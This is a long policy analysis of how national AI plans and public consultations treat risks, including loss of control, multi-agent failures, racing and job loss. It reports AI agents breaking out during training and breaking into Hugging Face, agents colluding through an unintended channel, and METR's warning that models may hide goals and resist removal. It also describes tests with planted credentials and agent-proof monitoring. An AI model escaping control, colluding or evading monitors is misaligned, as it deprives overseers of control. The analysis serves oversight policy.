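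The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations shows why faster research would be hard on rules that change slowly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about two to six a year. Take a factor of three, and a model that needs exactly 10^25 operations today:

- After two years at the normal pace: 10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations
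- After two years that contain six years of such gains: 10^25 ÷ 3⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations

In the second case, many more developers could afford to train an equally capable model, and their models would be far below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it would first have to know about it.

A plan would therefore need early warning of the acceleration. Companies could report how much of their research is done by AI, and let government testers examine models before staff use them internally as well as before public release. Testing before internal use matters because, as Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. A plan would also need someone with the power to change thresholds within weeks. None of the measures described so far comes close to meeting these needs.

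### Concentration of power

A ruler who wants to abolish elections needs soldiers, officials and police, and some of them may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check, and AI surveillance would make it easier to find people who object. An AI company far ahead of its rivals might also gain leverage over a government that depends on its systems.

The UN panel warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability. It reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, and that private firms produced 91% of notable models. These figures show that the industry is concentrated, but the evidence on whether anyone could use that concentration to seize power is mostly reasoning and historical analogy.

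Bengio and colleagues also say little about concentration of power. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions it in his foreword as one of their report's topics, but the report has no section on it.

Governments are in an awkward position here because they are among those who could hold this power. In their plans, they worry about depending on foreign companies and respond by building national computing power. Britain's twentyfold expansion of public research computers may reduce that dependence, but it does not limit what a British government could do with AI. A serious plan for this risk would restrict AI in policing, surveillance and the armed forces, give an independent body the access it needs to check compliance, and require more than one person to approve changes to the instructions of the most powerful systems. Ordinary competition policy would help limit the power of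 companies, but not that of the state.

### Failures among many agents

AI agents that are each safe alone can still fail as a group. One agent's mistake can become another's input. Agents that share the same underlying model can make the same error at the same moment, as when many banks' trading agents all sell at once. Agents can also collude without anyone telling them to.

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of such failures in deployed systems as of late 2025. The Hugging Face incident provided some. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They coordinated across separate runs through an internal software tool not designed for communication between agents, and some "sacrificed" themselves for the benefit of the group, which testing one agent alone could not have revealed.

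Nearly all government testing described in the plans concerns single models, and only nine of 684 American federal documents mention this risk. A plan that addressed it would fund tests of large groups of agents, require records of what agents send one another, and make it possible to trace an agent to the person or company responsible. It would also limit how many critical services depend on the same model. Countries would have to share incident reports because, as the UN panel observes, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

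### Racing between states

Many plans encourage a race to lead in AI, which is worse than omitting the risk. Becoming an AI leader is a goal in 59 of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded.

Suppose two governments would each prefer three more months of testing if the other did the same. Neither can see what happens inside the other's data centres, and each fears falling behind, so both skip the testing, an outcome they consider worse than mutual delay. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off for countries and companies, and the UN panel warns of a "race to the bottom".

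It is hard to measure how much safety work racing has displaced, since companies rarely disclose which safety tests they skipped. Defenders of racing think the greater danger is that an authoritarian rival gets powerful AI first. That is a serious argument for staying ahead, but a government that accepts it could still seek limits that bind both sides.

A government would have to state in its plan which limits it would accept if its rivals accepted them, and fund methods of checking compliance. A promise to "cooperate" would not be enough. A direct line for reporting AI accidents would be cheaper and easier to agree on. In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and indicated the need for an independent supervisory body, dpa-AFX reports. Such a declaration creates no limits by itself. Most countries have even less influence over the race. The UN panel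 cites a count of 118 countries, mainly in the global South, that are not engaged in major discussions on governing AI.

### Large-scale job loss

The plans say more about jobs than about the other risks in this section. Governments often promise training, and the American plan includes retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. But the plans don't address the possibility that there will be too few jobs to retrain people for.

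Earlier waves of automation destroyed jobs, but they also created new tasks that people did better than machines, and real wages eventually rose. Some economists expect the same again. Others argue that AI that does nearly every task better and more cheaply than people would also do the new tasks, so wages and employment could fall far. As income moved from workers to the owners of AI systems, governments that rely on wage taxes would lose revenue just as more people needed support.

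Existing data cannot settle whether AI will reduce employment. According to Bengio and colleagues, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could perform or assist with, but this could equally raise workers' output or replace them. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. Young people may be an early exception, as the UN panel reports a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.

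Studies of retraining show mixed results even for ordinary job losses, so a plan should specify what happens if retraining fails. It could include income support and a source of tax revenue that take effect under set conditions, such as a given fall in employment within a year.

### The moral status of AI systems

If some AI systems could suffer or had interests of their own, people might be mistreating very large numbers of them, because a company can run millions of copies of one model. But a government that mistakenly granted protections to systems with no inner life could make them harder to switch off, which would make loss of control more likely.

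Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in an AI system. Models learn from human writing, so a model's statement that it has feelings is weak evidence either way. Bengio and colleagues define deception and similar capabilities without assuming anything about whether AI systems have experiences, and they do not assess whether these systems deserve moral consideration. They note that as people become more emotionally attached to AI systems, some may try to free the systems from restrictions for ethical reasons.

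Like the main scientific assessment, the plans do not address the moral status of AI systems, so this omission is easier to excuse than that of loss of control. A proportionate measure would be small. Governments could fund research on how to assess AI systems for moral status and require an agency to report on the results.

### Why misuse gets measures

The plans cover biological and cyber misuse much better, above all the American plan. One explanation is that the evidence is stronger, which is clearly true for cyberattacks. Attackers can use AI models to find software flaws, and the UN panel describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. The panel also reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after adopting advanced models.

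The evidence is less clear for biology. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But the most relevant studies compare novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet, and Bengio and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Early studies found little or no effect, while a more recent one found that the model helped substantially. The American plan still uses its firmest wording in its biosecurity chapter, so the strength of the evidence cannot fully explain how firmly the plan treats a risk.

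Administrative convenience probably explains more of the plans' focus on misuse. Misuse has a human culprit, and governments have had agencies to deal with terrorists and hackers for decades. An attacker also has to pass through places where a government can intervene, such as a company that sells synthetic DNA. Measures against misuse leave most AI businesses free to carry on as before. No established agency handles loss of control, which has no human culprit. Measures against racing or concentrated power would restrain the government that writes the plan.

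Governments also do less about misuse when action is inconvenient. Specialised AI tools for biology can help design toxins and pathogens, but only 3% of 375 such tools had safeguards, according to a survey cited by Bengio and colleagues. The American plan relies on screening DNA orders instead of restricting the tools.

### The case for leaving risks out

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, argues that talk of AGI distracts from the harms AI already causes. The argument has some merit, since ministers have limited time and companies benefit when people discuss their products as nearly all-powerful. But the plans contain little evidence that omitting AGI leads governments to pay more attention to present harms. The American plan omits AGI and also directs NIST to remove diversity and misinformation from its risk guide. Some measures, including incident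 reports and independent tests, help address both present harms and the risks of AGI. Loss of control is also now partly a present problem, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be AGI.

Another defence, that dangerous subjects belong in security strategies or classified documents, justifies withholding some details but is much less convincing as a reason not to mention a risk at all. A published list of the weaknesses that testers found in a power company's defences would help attackers, and researchers already withhold parts of their results on biological weapons. But hospitals, power companies and local governments cannot prepare from a plan they are not allowed to read, and legislators cannot fund it properly. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a secret plan exists. The British government discusses at least one such subject in public. The AI Security Institute's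 *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour among the areas that two years of official testing covered.

Uncertainty is the most defensible reason for leaving a risk out of a plan. Experts disagree sharply about whether severe loss of control is plausible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

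Governments act despite uncertainty elsewhere in the same documents. Clifford based Britain's plan for computing power on a forecast of how much AI would grow by 2029. The OECD considers four futures plausible for 2030, from a halt in progress to AI that matches people at most cognitive work. A plan can prepare for all four with conditional promises that impose little burden if the danger never arrives. For example, a plan might say, "If a test finds that a model can copy itself to outside computers, the ministry will decide within ten days whether its developer may continue to run it." The government would have to prepare the legal power and the test, but would restrict nobody until a model failed.

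### Measures that do not name the risk

Mowshowitz reads the American plan as unadmitted preparation for AGI. This suggests a more practical argument, that research on controlling AI systems is equally useful whatever officials call it, and that naming the risk might even have lost the measures their political support. Britain provides some evidence for this view, since its institute tests for autonomous behaviour even though the 2025 plan does not mention loss of control.

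But Britain's institute grew out of the Bletchley summit, where the host government openly named the risk. A new agency working only from a plan's text may choose different tests, as cybersecurity shows.

Suppose a plan tells an agency to test whether AI can help people carry out cyberattacks. The testers ask a model to break into a practice network and record how far it gets. If it does well, the natural remedies are to train it to refuse such requests or to sell it only to customers who pass a check, both of which assume that the danger begins with a person's request.

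A test for autonomous behaviour begins with a harmless request, such as repairing a piece of software. The testers might leave an administrator's password where the model can find it and watch whether the model uses it to get around a restriction. They would repeat the test with many agents at once and look for signs that the agents had recognised it as a test. The remedies are also different: tighter permissions, better isolation, and monitoring that the agents cannot access.

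OpenAI's agents broke out during cybersecurity training and evaluations. A misuse test could have shown that they were very good at hacking, and the developer could have responded by keeping the model away from criminals. That would not have protected Hugging Face, because no criminal was involved.

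## Public consultations: what was asked for and what was adopted

The White House left loss of control out of America's AI Action Plan even though experts had raised it. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) that AI systems could plausibly end up with goals nobody intended, conceal them and resist attempts to remove them. Its letter was one of more than 10,000 comments on what the plan should contain. The comments are much better evidence of what people asked for than of why the White House chose what it did.

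### How the White House collected comments

President Trump ordered the plan in January 2025 with a deadline of 180 days. On 6 February the White House science office published a request for information, and it accepted suggestions from the public until 15 March. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, gives the official count as 10,068 submissions in *Comments Received in Response to*. That count excludes duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. Lower figures come from early counts, such as the 8,755 that the law firm Mintz (2025) reported in March.

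The White House wanted actions that would sustain American dominance in AI and keep needless burdens off private companies. Commenters therefore had a reason to present their requests as ways to beat China. OpenAI (2025) opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's order.

A federal agency that makes a regulation generally has to publish a proposed text, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). The Action Plan is not a regulation, so the White House had few such obligations to commenters. It published no draft and did not explain in the plan which suggestions it accepted or why. The plan's first recommendation is another request for information, limited to federal regulations that hinder AI.

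### Who wrote, and what they wanted

About 93% of the comments came from individuals, according to the think tank Institute for Progress's analysis *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Around 95% of these concerned copyright, and many dealt with AI's effects on artists. Most were very short and negative.

People decided for themselves whether to comment, and there was only about one comment for every 34,000 Americans, so the comments are not representative of American opinion, although *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) calls them a representative snapshot of it. AI consultations also attract form letters. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, one from an animation artist and one from the owner of a small animation business, that accuse OpenAI and Google of seeking special exceptions to copyright law.

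Carvão and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the scoring tool for AI policies described earlier, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the comments. The model labelled each sender as Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society, and assigned up to two of six worldviews:

- **Accelerationist:** fast development with little regulation
- **Responsible AI:** fairness, transparency and accountability
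- **Open AI:** open models and shared data
- **Safety:** protection from catastrophic and long-term risks
- **Public interest:** rights, consent and a fair share of the benefits
- **National security:** AI as a strategic asset

In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of senders and 85% of worldviews. But two models can make the same mistake, especially when they follow the same instructions. These instructions list "containment" as a typical phrase of both safety advocates and national security hawks. They also require anything that stresses American leadership in international competition to be labeled as national security, so the safety label may miss some requests for safety testing.

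The civil society group is a bigger problem because it mixes individuals with charities, universities, trade associations and large companies such as PepsiCo. It contains 9,318 of the 9,583 comments the researchers kept. On IFP's figures, roughly 95% of the group must be individuals, so its totals mostly describe people worried about copyright. The model also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam", so the totals slightly understate outright opposition.

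A close reading of 45 submissions from organisations showed that nearly all the technology companies wanted American leadership and more investment in infrastructure. Many also wanted one federal standard in place of state laws. They disagreed about oversight. IBM and Microsoft favoured voluntary testing and documentation, partly because customers will not adopt systems they distrust. Venture capital firms wanted the least regulation, and True Ventures called impact assessments for algorithms a "gut punch to startups".

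Advocacy groups and academics asked for bias audits, ways for people to challenge decisions made with AI, and room for states to pass their own laws. When they wrote about safety, they mostly meant protection from discrimination, surveillance and political manipulation.

Some organisations raised catastrophic risk. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations' submissions and found 605 about evidence of AI's risks, compared with 1,129 about infrastructure. A recommendation could count under several topics. The 605 included calls for mandatory testing of frontier models, incident reporting, and advance plans for how the government would respond depending on what the evidence showed.

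### What reached the plan

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. It found that the White House had adopted three common requests: training in AI skills, data centres with the electricity to run them, and cooperation between government and industry. The plan leaves out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, which were also common requests. Few organisations had asked for action against "woke AI", but the White House made it a priority.

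Copyright was by far the most common subject in the consultation, but the plan does not mention it. The omission wasn't a clear win for the companies either, since OpenAI had asked the government to protect its ability to train models on copyrighted material.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) uses software to compare the topics in the comments with those in the plan. It concludes that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and reflects less of individuals' worries about how AI affects their lives. This fits IAPP's comparison, but matching topics does not establish whose position the plan adopted, because a company that wants to abolish state AI laws and a civil rights group that defends them are writing about the same topic.

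The table compares the four priority actions METR recommended with the adopted text. It splits the second action in two because the White House treated its parts differently.

| Priority action requested | Closest measure in the plan | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Help developers improve information security and internal controls | Security agencies help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees | Mostly adopted |
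| 2a. Set standards for how and when developers test for weapons and hacking abilities | CAISI tests for these abilities in partnership with developers | Weakened |
| 2b. Set the same kind of standards for autonomy, automated AI research and evading control | None | Dropped |
| 3. Prepare to require reports on large training runs, outside oversight and stronger security | None | Dropped |
| 4. Measure how far AI has automated research and how much industries rely on it | Studies of AI adoption and its effects on jobs and wages | Weakened |

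METR asked for a scale of security levels for AI developers, with the highest able to stop most attacks by the best state hackers. The White House plan proposed technical standards this strict only for military and intelligence data centres. METR also considered the risk that a model could copy itself out of its developer's systems, a threat the plan does not list.

The White House's choices are clearest in its response to METR's second action. It kept a weaker version of the part about people misusing AI and dropped the part about AI systems evading control. Lack of legal power is a poor explanation for the difference, because METR had addressed both parts to the same agency, NIST, in one recommendation and argued that none of its four actions needed a new regulatory framework. The White House may have doubted the risk of AI systems evading control, or thought the tests for it too immature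 to standardise.

METR asked the White House budget office to approve more AI questions in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to tens of thousands of firms. The plan's fourth action names the same survey, but it tells agencies to study adoption, jobs and wages using data they already collect. Such a study could show how many firms use AI, but it would not reveal that AI systems were doing most of the research at a frontier developer, which is the early warning METR wanted.

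### Did companies that warn of danger ask for protection from it?

In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk to AI researchers, Future of Life Institute policy director Brakel (2025) accuses the leading AI companies of describing massive risks in podcasts but lobbying about lesser matters in Washington. He cites OpenAI's interest in a tax credit for training engineers to heat and ventilate data centres. He also accuses the companies of treating any regulation as surrender to China, and of using federal preemption to stop states from acting. He says a serious plan would include mandatory tests for weapons risks, a way to shut down every model, and a moratorium on AI that copies or improves itself.

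His claim that almost all the commenters agreed NIST would be a good oversight body can't be right. Most commenters were individuals writing about copyright, and even among the organisations' recommendations that named a part of government, only about 6% named NIST, according to IFP.

OpenAI told the White House that AGI was approaching and made proposals on five subjects: preemption of state laws, exports, copyright, infrastructure (including workforce training) and government use of AI. Safety testing comes under preemption. Companies that volunteered to work with the Commerce Department on the risks of their models would in return get relief from state laws, including laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI also listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages.

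The White House adopted much of what OpenAI offered in its proposed trade, including voluntary testing and checks on foreign models for backdoors. In return, it offered only pressure on states through federal funding and an FCC review. A plan could not have granted full preemption of state laws, which requires an act of Congress, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

Brakel's criticism applies much less to Anthropic's submission. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that developers "should be required to test their systems" if there is evidence of critical national security risks. The company also wanted to keep the government's AI Safety Institute, improve security at frontier laboratories and tighten export controls. It did discuss infrastructure, predicting that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. The White House kept the institute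 under its new name but did not make testing mandatory.

A company's own submission may also understate what it supports, because companies can leave safety to a shared body. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support to work on the secure development of frontier systems, submitted its own *Response to the Request for Information* (2025). Still, IFP found that frontier developers tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks more than other organisations did. Brakel seems right about the general pattern but too sweeping about Anthropic, at least in this consultation. The submissions can't show what any company said in private meetings.

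### Consultations in three countries

The American process was no less responsive than most. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Its American case is the Commerce Department's 2024 consultation on open-weight models.

| | Australia, 2023 | Colombia, 2024 | United States, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to comment | About nine weeks | About nine days | About five weeks |
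| Written responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36%) | Academia (58%) | Individuals (74%) |
| Official reply | Report linking concerns to measures | Statement that comments improved the text | General acknowledgement |

Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and the final version six days after it closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had included relevant contributions. They found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not show which changes came from the public.

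Of the three governments, Australia did the most. Officials held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, then published a response that cited individual submissions and promised a temporary expert group on AI guardrails. Aaronson and Moreno still do not count Australia as responsive, because they found that none of the three really changed its policies after hearing the comments. That seems harsh, because Australia set up a body in answer to requests for specialised oversight. But it later dropped its proposal for mandatory guardrails, so the influence of the comments may not have lasted.

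### Who brings the evidence

A common worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea on 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. They excluded form letters and comments shorter than two pages, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared groups after adjusting for length.

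Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Thirty-eight organisations of various kinds accounted for 55% of all citations to an organisation's own work, and self-citation was not mainly a business habit.

This is decent evidence that companies do not dominate through the evidence they cite in their comments. They may still have influence in other ways, since they can lobby officials, testify in Congress and use the media. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether officials used the evidence or how good it was. They suggest that heavy self-citation narrows the evidence that officials see, but sometimes the commenter ran the relevant study. For example, METR cited its own measurements of how well AI systems do AI research, a subject on which few others had data.

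### Why a match does not prove influence

Several groups recognised their own ideas in the Action Plan, as the Federation of American Scientists did with the toolbox for buying AI. Some of these matches would have occurred by chance. Organisations made 4,784 recommendations, about 46 for each of the plan's 103 bullets, so almost anything the White House wrote would have matched one of them.

The White House and a commenter can also want the same thing independently. Trump favoured deregulation before the consultation opened, and companies knew this when they wrote. Even the specific match on the Census Bureau's survey may have another source. METR's letter supported a request for more AI questions that was already before the budget office, so officials hardly needed the letter to learn of the survey.

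Comments may have had an effect even where the final text omits what they requested. Artists and AI companies wanted opposite things on copyright, and the White House may have said nothing about it to avoid a fight with either. Comments can also stop a measure that officials had planned, and the final text would not show this.

Research on binding regulations has the same difficulty, though researchers can usually compare the proposed text with the final one. Some studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues find that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence, while others find at best weak links between commenters' requests and the rules' content. One study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited comments, they made no accompanying change to the binding text.

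A published draft of the Action Plan would have made the influence of public comments easier to trace. If the draft had included standards for testing whether models evade control, and the final plan had omitted them, researchers could have looked for comments that opposed them. Emails and drafting notes would be even more useful, because they could show whether anyone at the White House had discussed METR's warning.

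## Reactions to published plans and explanations of cross-party acceptance

The White House left METR's warning about uncontrollable AI out of America's AI Action Plan, but several organisations that share METR's fears welcomed the plan, as did investors who think those fears hold back progress. Democrats in Congress condemned it, and opposition parties in Britain and Canada attacked their governments' plans. People with opposite views of AI seem able to agree on measures that require little sacrifice, but rival parties rarely endorse a plan that only one of them wrote.

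### Reactions to the American plan

*Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House press release issued the day after the plan was published, lists more than 50 endorsements. Almost all come from companies, trade associations and groups that favour free markets, and many praise the parts of the plan that help their own business. The National Mining Association welcomed the protection of coal plants, and the realtors' association wanted similar permitting rules for housing.

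Officials chose and trimmed these quotations. Only Anthropic's mentions catastrophic risks. The White House version omits three positions from Anthropic's full statement, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. The statement calls for national rules that make developers report publicly on safety testing, criticises the decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China, and opposes blocking state AI laws if the federal government fails to act.

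*Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) contains 16 statements and includes many more critics. Ten statements are hostile, five are favourable and one is mixed. Neither collection is a representative sample, but together with other statements from the same weeks they show roughly who supported the plan and who opposed it.

| Group | Verdict | Liked | Objected to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
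| AI companies | Favourable | Faster permits, federal use of AI, fewer rules | Little, apart from Anthropic's points on transparency, chips and state laws |
| Safety advocates | Favourable, with reservations | Safety research, model testing, biosecurity, chip controls | Silence on AGI and loss of control; pressure on states |
| Advocates of faster development | Very favourable | Deregulation, open models, the optimistic tone | Very little |
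| Civil rights and consumer groups | Mostly hostile | Open models and testing, in one case | Pressure on states, the neutrality rule, no protection from biased algorithms |
| Labour groups | Hostile | Nothing they mentioned | Favours to technology companies, harm to workers |
| Democrats in Congress | Hostile | Nothing they mentioned | The neutrality order, pressure on states, lack of guardrails, energy policy |
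| Republicans in Congress | Favourable, with at least one exception | American leadership, deregulation, infrastructure | Water use and pressure on states, in one case |

Safety advocates had expected Trump's AI Action Plan to be much worse. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the plan "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who was "pretty happy" with a lot of it. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute considered it a start, but a missed opportunity to talk about loss of control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* found a surprisingly strong focus on safety. It also warned, as few others did, that exporting American AI to buyers with poor security could give malicious actors access to dangerous capabilities.

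People who want faster development saw the same plan as a turn away from the safety movement. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, presents it as part of a shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours growth and deregulation, fits this group less clearly. Its *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the plan "a giant leap in the right direction", but also considers extremely powerful autonomous AI plausible within 18 months and argues that leading developers should not be able to withhold relevant information from the government. The think tank's praise isn't quite independent, because Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, had been a fellow there and returned after he left the White House.

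Some opposition came before anyone outside government had read the plan. The day before publication, more than 90 organisations, including unions and environmental and consumer groups, launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan", according to AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*. In a joint statement that the AI Now Institute helped to organise, they criticised Trump's January order for seeking a plan that would create "a false choice between safety and innovation". Demand Progress, which campaigns against corporate power, and 142 other groups wrote to Trump to oppose the pressure on states, though Demand Progress said it was still reviewing the plan.

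Charlie Bullock, who had listed the plan's highlights for the Institute for Law & AI, told Transformer that people liked it because it recognised that safety and innovation are not in conflict. He and the coalition shared this principle but had different kinds of safety in mind, and they reached opposite verdicts on the plan. Bullock had praised the work on interpretability and testing, while the coalition wanted teachers, parents and workers, among others, to drive decisions about where institutions use AI and whether they use some kinds at all.

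Other critics responded to specific provisions. The American Civil Liberties Union said that pressure on states would weaken protection from biased AI in hiring, health care and policing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends free speech online, argued that the government may choose which AI services it buys but may not punish a developer for offering other customers a model whose output reflects views the government dislikes. The union federation AFL-CIO called the plan "a massive giveaway to Big Tech". Unions also sought protections through bargaining, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* reports that a hospitality workers' union had already won some from casinos.

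The Democrats' statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, began with the order against "woke AI". They said they supported neutral models trained on facts and science, and accused the administration of telling developers to adopt Trump's ideology or be punished. They also feared that states would lose federal money if they protected the public, and that companies could release powerful models with no accountability. Republicans mostly praised the plan. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Praises Administration's Bold Strategy for Maintaining American AI Leadership* is typical. But Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, criticised the water use of data centres and the pressure on state laws.

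### Were the two camps closer than the two parties?

People worried about AI and people unworried about it both welcomed the plan overall, while Republicans and Democrats split over it. These verdicts support the idea that the first two groups agreed more than the parties did, but they overstate both the depth of that agreement and the depth of the partisan divide.

Safety advocates judged the plan against very low expectations. Transformer's editor, for example, had expected it to ignore AI's risks entirely. Relief that the plan included a chapter on biosecurity did not imply that advocates considered the chapter adequate, and several said it was not.

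Safety advocates agreed more with the Democrats than with the investors about what the plan lacked. Advocates and Democrats both wanted stronger safeguards and worried about the pressure on states. The Democrats also cited AGI as a reason for guardrails, which the White House had not done.

In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Democrats did not object to the plan's safety measures, such as interpretability research, frontier testing and DNA screening. Their silence is weak evidence of support, but it is consistent with the view in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* that many of the provisions belong to an emerging consensus between the parties. According to that analysis, the funding condition and the neutrality rule were the provisions most likely to divide them. The funding condition would probably trouble Republicans too, it said, because many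 of them value the independence of states.

Democrats who had left office were sometimes more supportive of the plan. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, endorsed it, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. Some Democrats in office later used the plan to criticize the administration. At a hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, contrasted the plan's emphasis on free markets with the administration's habit of taking shares of companies' revenue or equity, in a statement published by the committee's Democrats.

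### Canada and Britain

The Conservatives and the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) both criticized AI for All, the strategy of Mark Carney's Liberal government in Canada, in June 2026. Melissa Lantsman, the deputy Conservative leader, said the strategy had lofty goals but no plan to deliver them, according to Western Standard, a conservative news site. She said it lacked details on privacy and security, and doubted the government's forecasts of new jobs when the country had lost more than 112,000 since January. Avi Lewis, the NDP leader, called the strategy "heavy on hype" and accused the government of ignoring how business adoption of AI would affect young workers.

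Lantsman and Lewis both asked for "guardrails", but Lantsman was talking about privacy and security, while Lewis wanted a regulatory framework like those for banking and forestry. Each might well have voted against the measures the other had in mind.

Organisations outside Parliament responded more favourably. Narcity's *Quick Quotes* includes praise from OpenAI and Mozilla, which liked the plan's support for open-source AI. Bea Bruske, president of the Canadian Labour Congress, wanted stronger laws and independent oversight but welcomed the government's "proactive approach". The NDP, which the Congress helped to found, was harsher than the unions. This suggests opposition parties have reasons beyond a plan's content to attack it. Nobody quoted in either article mentioned catastrophic risk, so the Canadian case cannot show whether people worried about AI agreed with those who were not.

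In Britain, the Conservative technology spokesman Alan Mak called Labour's January 2025 plan uninspiring and attacked the government for shelving £1.3 billion of computing projects. He argued that Labour would fail to use AI to speed up growth, but he didn't dispute the goal. The two parties' policies were similar, and Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, had helped the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak organise the Bletchley summit.

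### Reports that both American parties wrote

Republicans and Democrats have endorsed the same AI document when they wrote it together. Two senators from each party, led by the Democratic majority leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024 after nine private forums with companies, researchers and advocates. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research. It also asked Senate committees to assess how likely and how dangerous AGI would be, and to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release.

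The House task force of December 2024 had 12 members from each party, and its recommendations often match the later Action Plan. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, Obernolte drew on his work as the task force's Republican co-chair to introduce a hearing on the plan.

Critics said that both documents secured agreement by leaving out disputed issues. Civil society groups complained that the Senate roadmap was generous with research money and vague about protecting people from AI. The charge of omission is fair on the hardest questions. The senators left mandatory testing to committees. The House task force described the arguments for and against preemption and recommended a study of existing rules. This only postponed the dispute, and within a year the parties were fighting over preemption.

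The criticism is less fair on extreme risk, because the four senators mentioned AGI and asked how dangerous it would be, which is more than the White House did a year later. However, nobody has to give anything up to ask a committee to look into a danger.

### The Gladstone report

The State Department commissioned a report that called for much more. Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government on AI risks, published it in March 2024 after interviewing more than 200 people in government, AI companies and research. The report warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". It named both misuse of AI as a weapon and loss of control over it as routes to catastrophe.

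The plan called for Congress to create a federal AI agency. Developers would need the agency's permission to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The plan also called for the government to tighten controls on the manufacture and export of AI chips and to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models.

The report carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the State Department. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time magazine that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on computing power. No administration has adopted it, created the agency or required a licence to train a model. The government continued to control chip exports, but it had begun to do so in 2022, before Gladstone started work.

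Developers would have fiercely resisted the report's remedies whatever the stated reason for them, so the word "extinction" may not explain why the report failed. No politician had a stake in defending it either, because a contractor had written it.

### Tone, next steps and good drafting

Mowshowitz offers three reasons why people worried and unworried about AI could both like the Action Plan.

The first explanation is that worried readers cared about the measures, while many unworried readers cared about the tone, which was defiant and optimistic. Two reactions give this some support. One commentator Mowshowitz quotes praised the administration for stepping away from pessimism, and the technology founder who posts online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster development, jokingly told Ball he had dropped his crown. If this explanation is right, the same measures in a gloomier document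 would have lost the support of unworried readers.

Tone did not win over opposing parties. The attack on "woke" AI pleased many conservatives, but it was the first thing the Democrats objected to. Carney took a milder tone, promising a "positive, pragmatic and prudent approach", but both opposition parties criticized the lack of detail.

Mowshowitz's second reason is that both camps wanted the same next steps, even if they disagreed about where AI was heading. A company that expects AI to bring only better business software still needs that software to work reliably, so it benefits from better testing. This explains much of the agreement in July 2025. It also implies that the agreement should weaken once one camp wants to go further, and it had weakened by June 2026.

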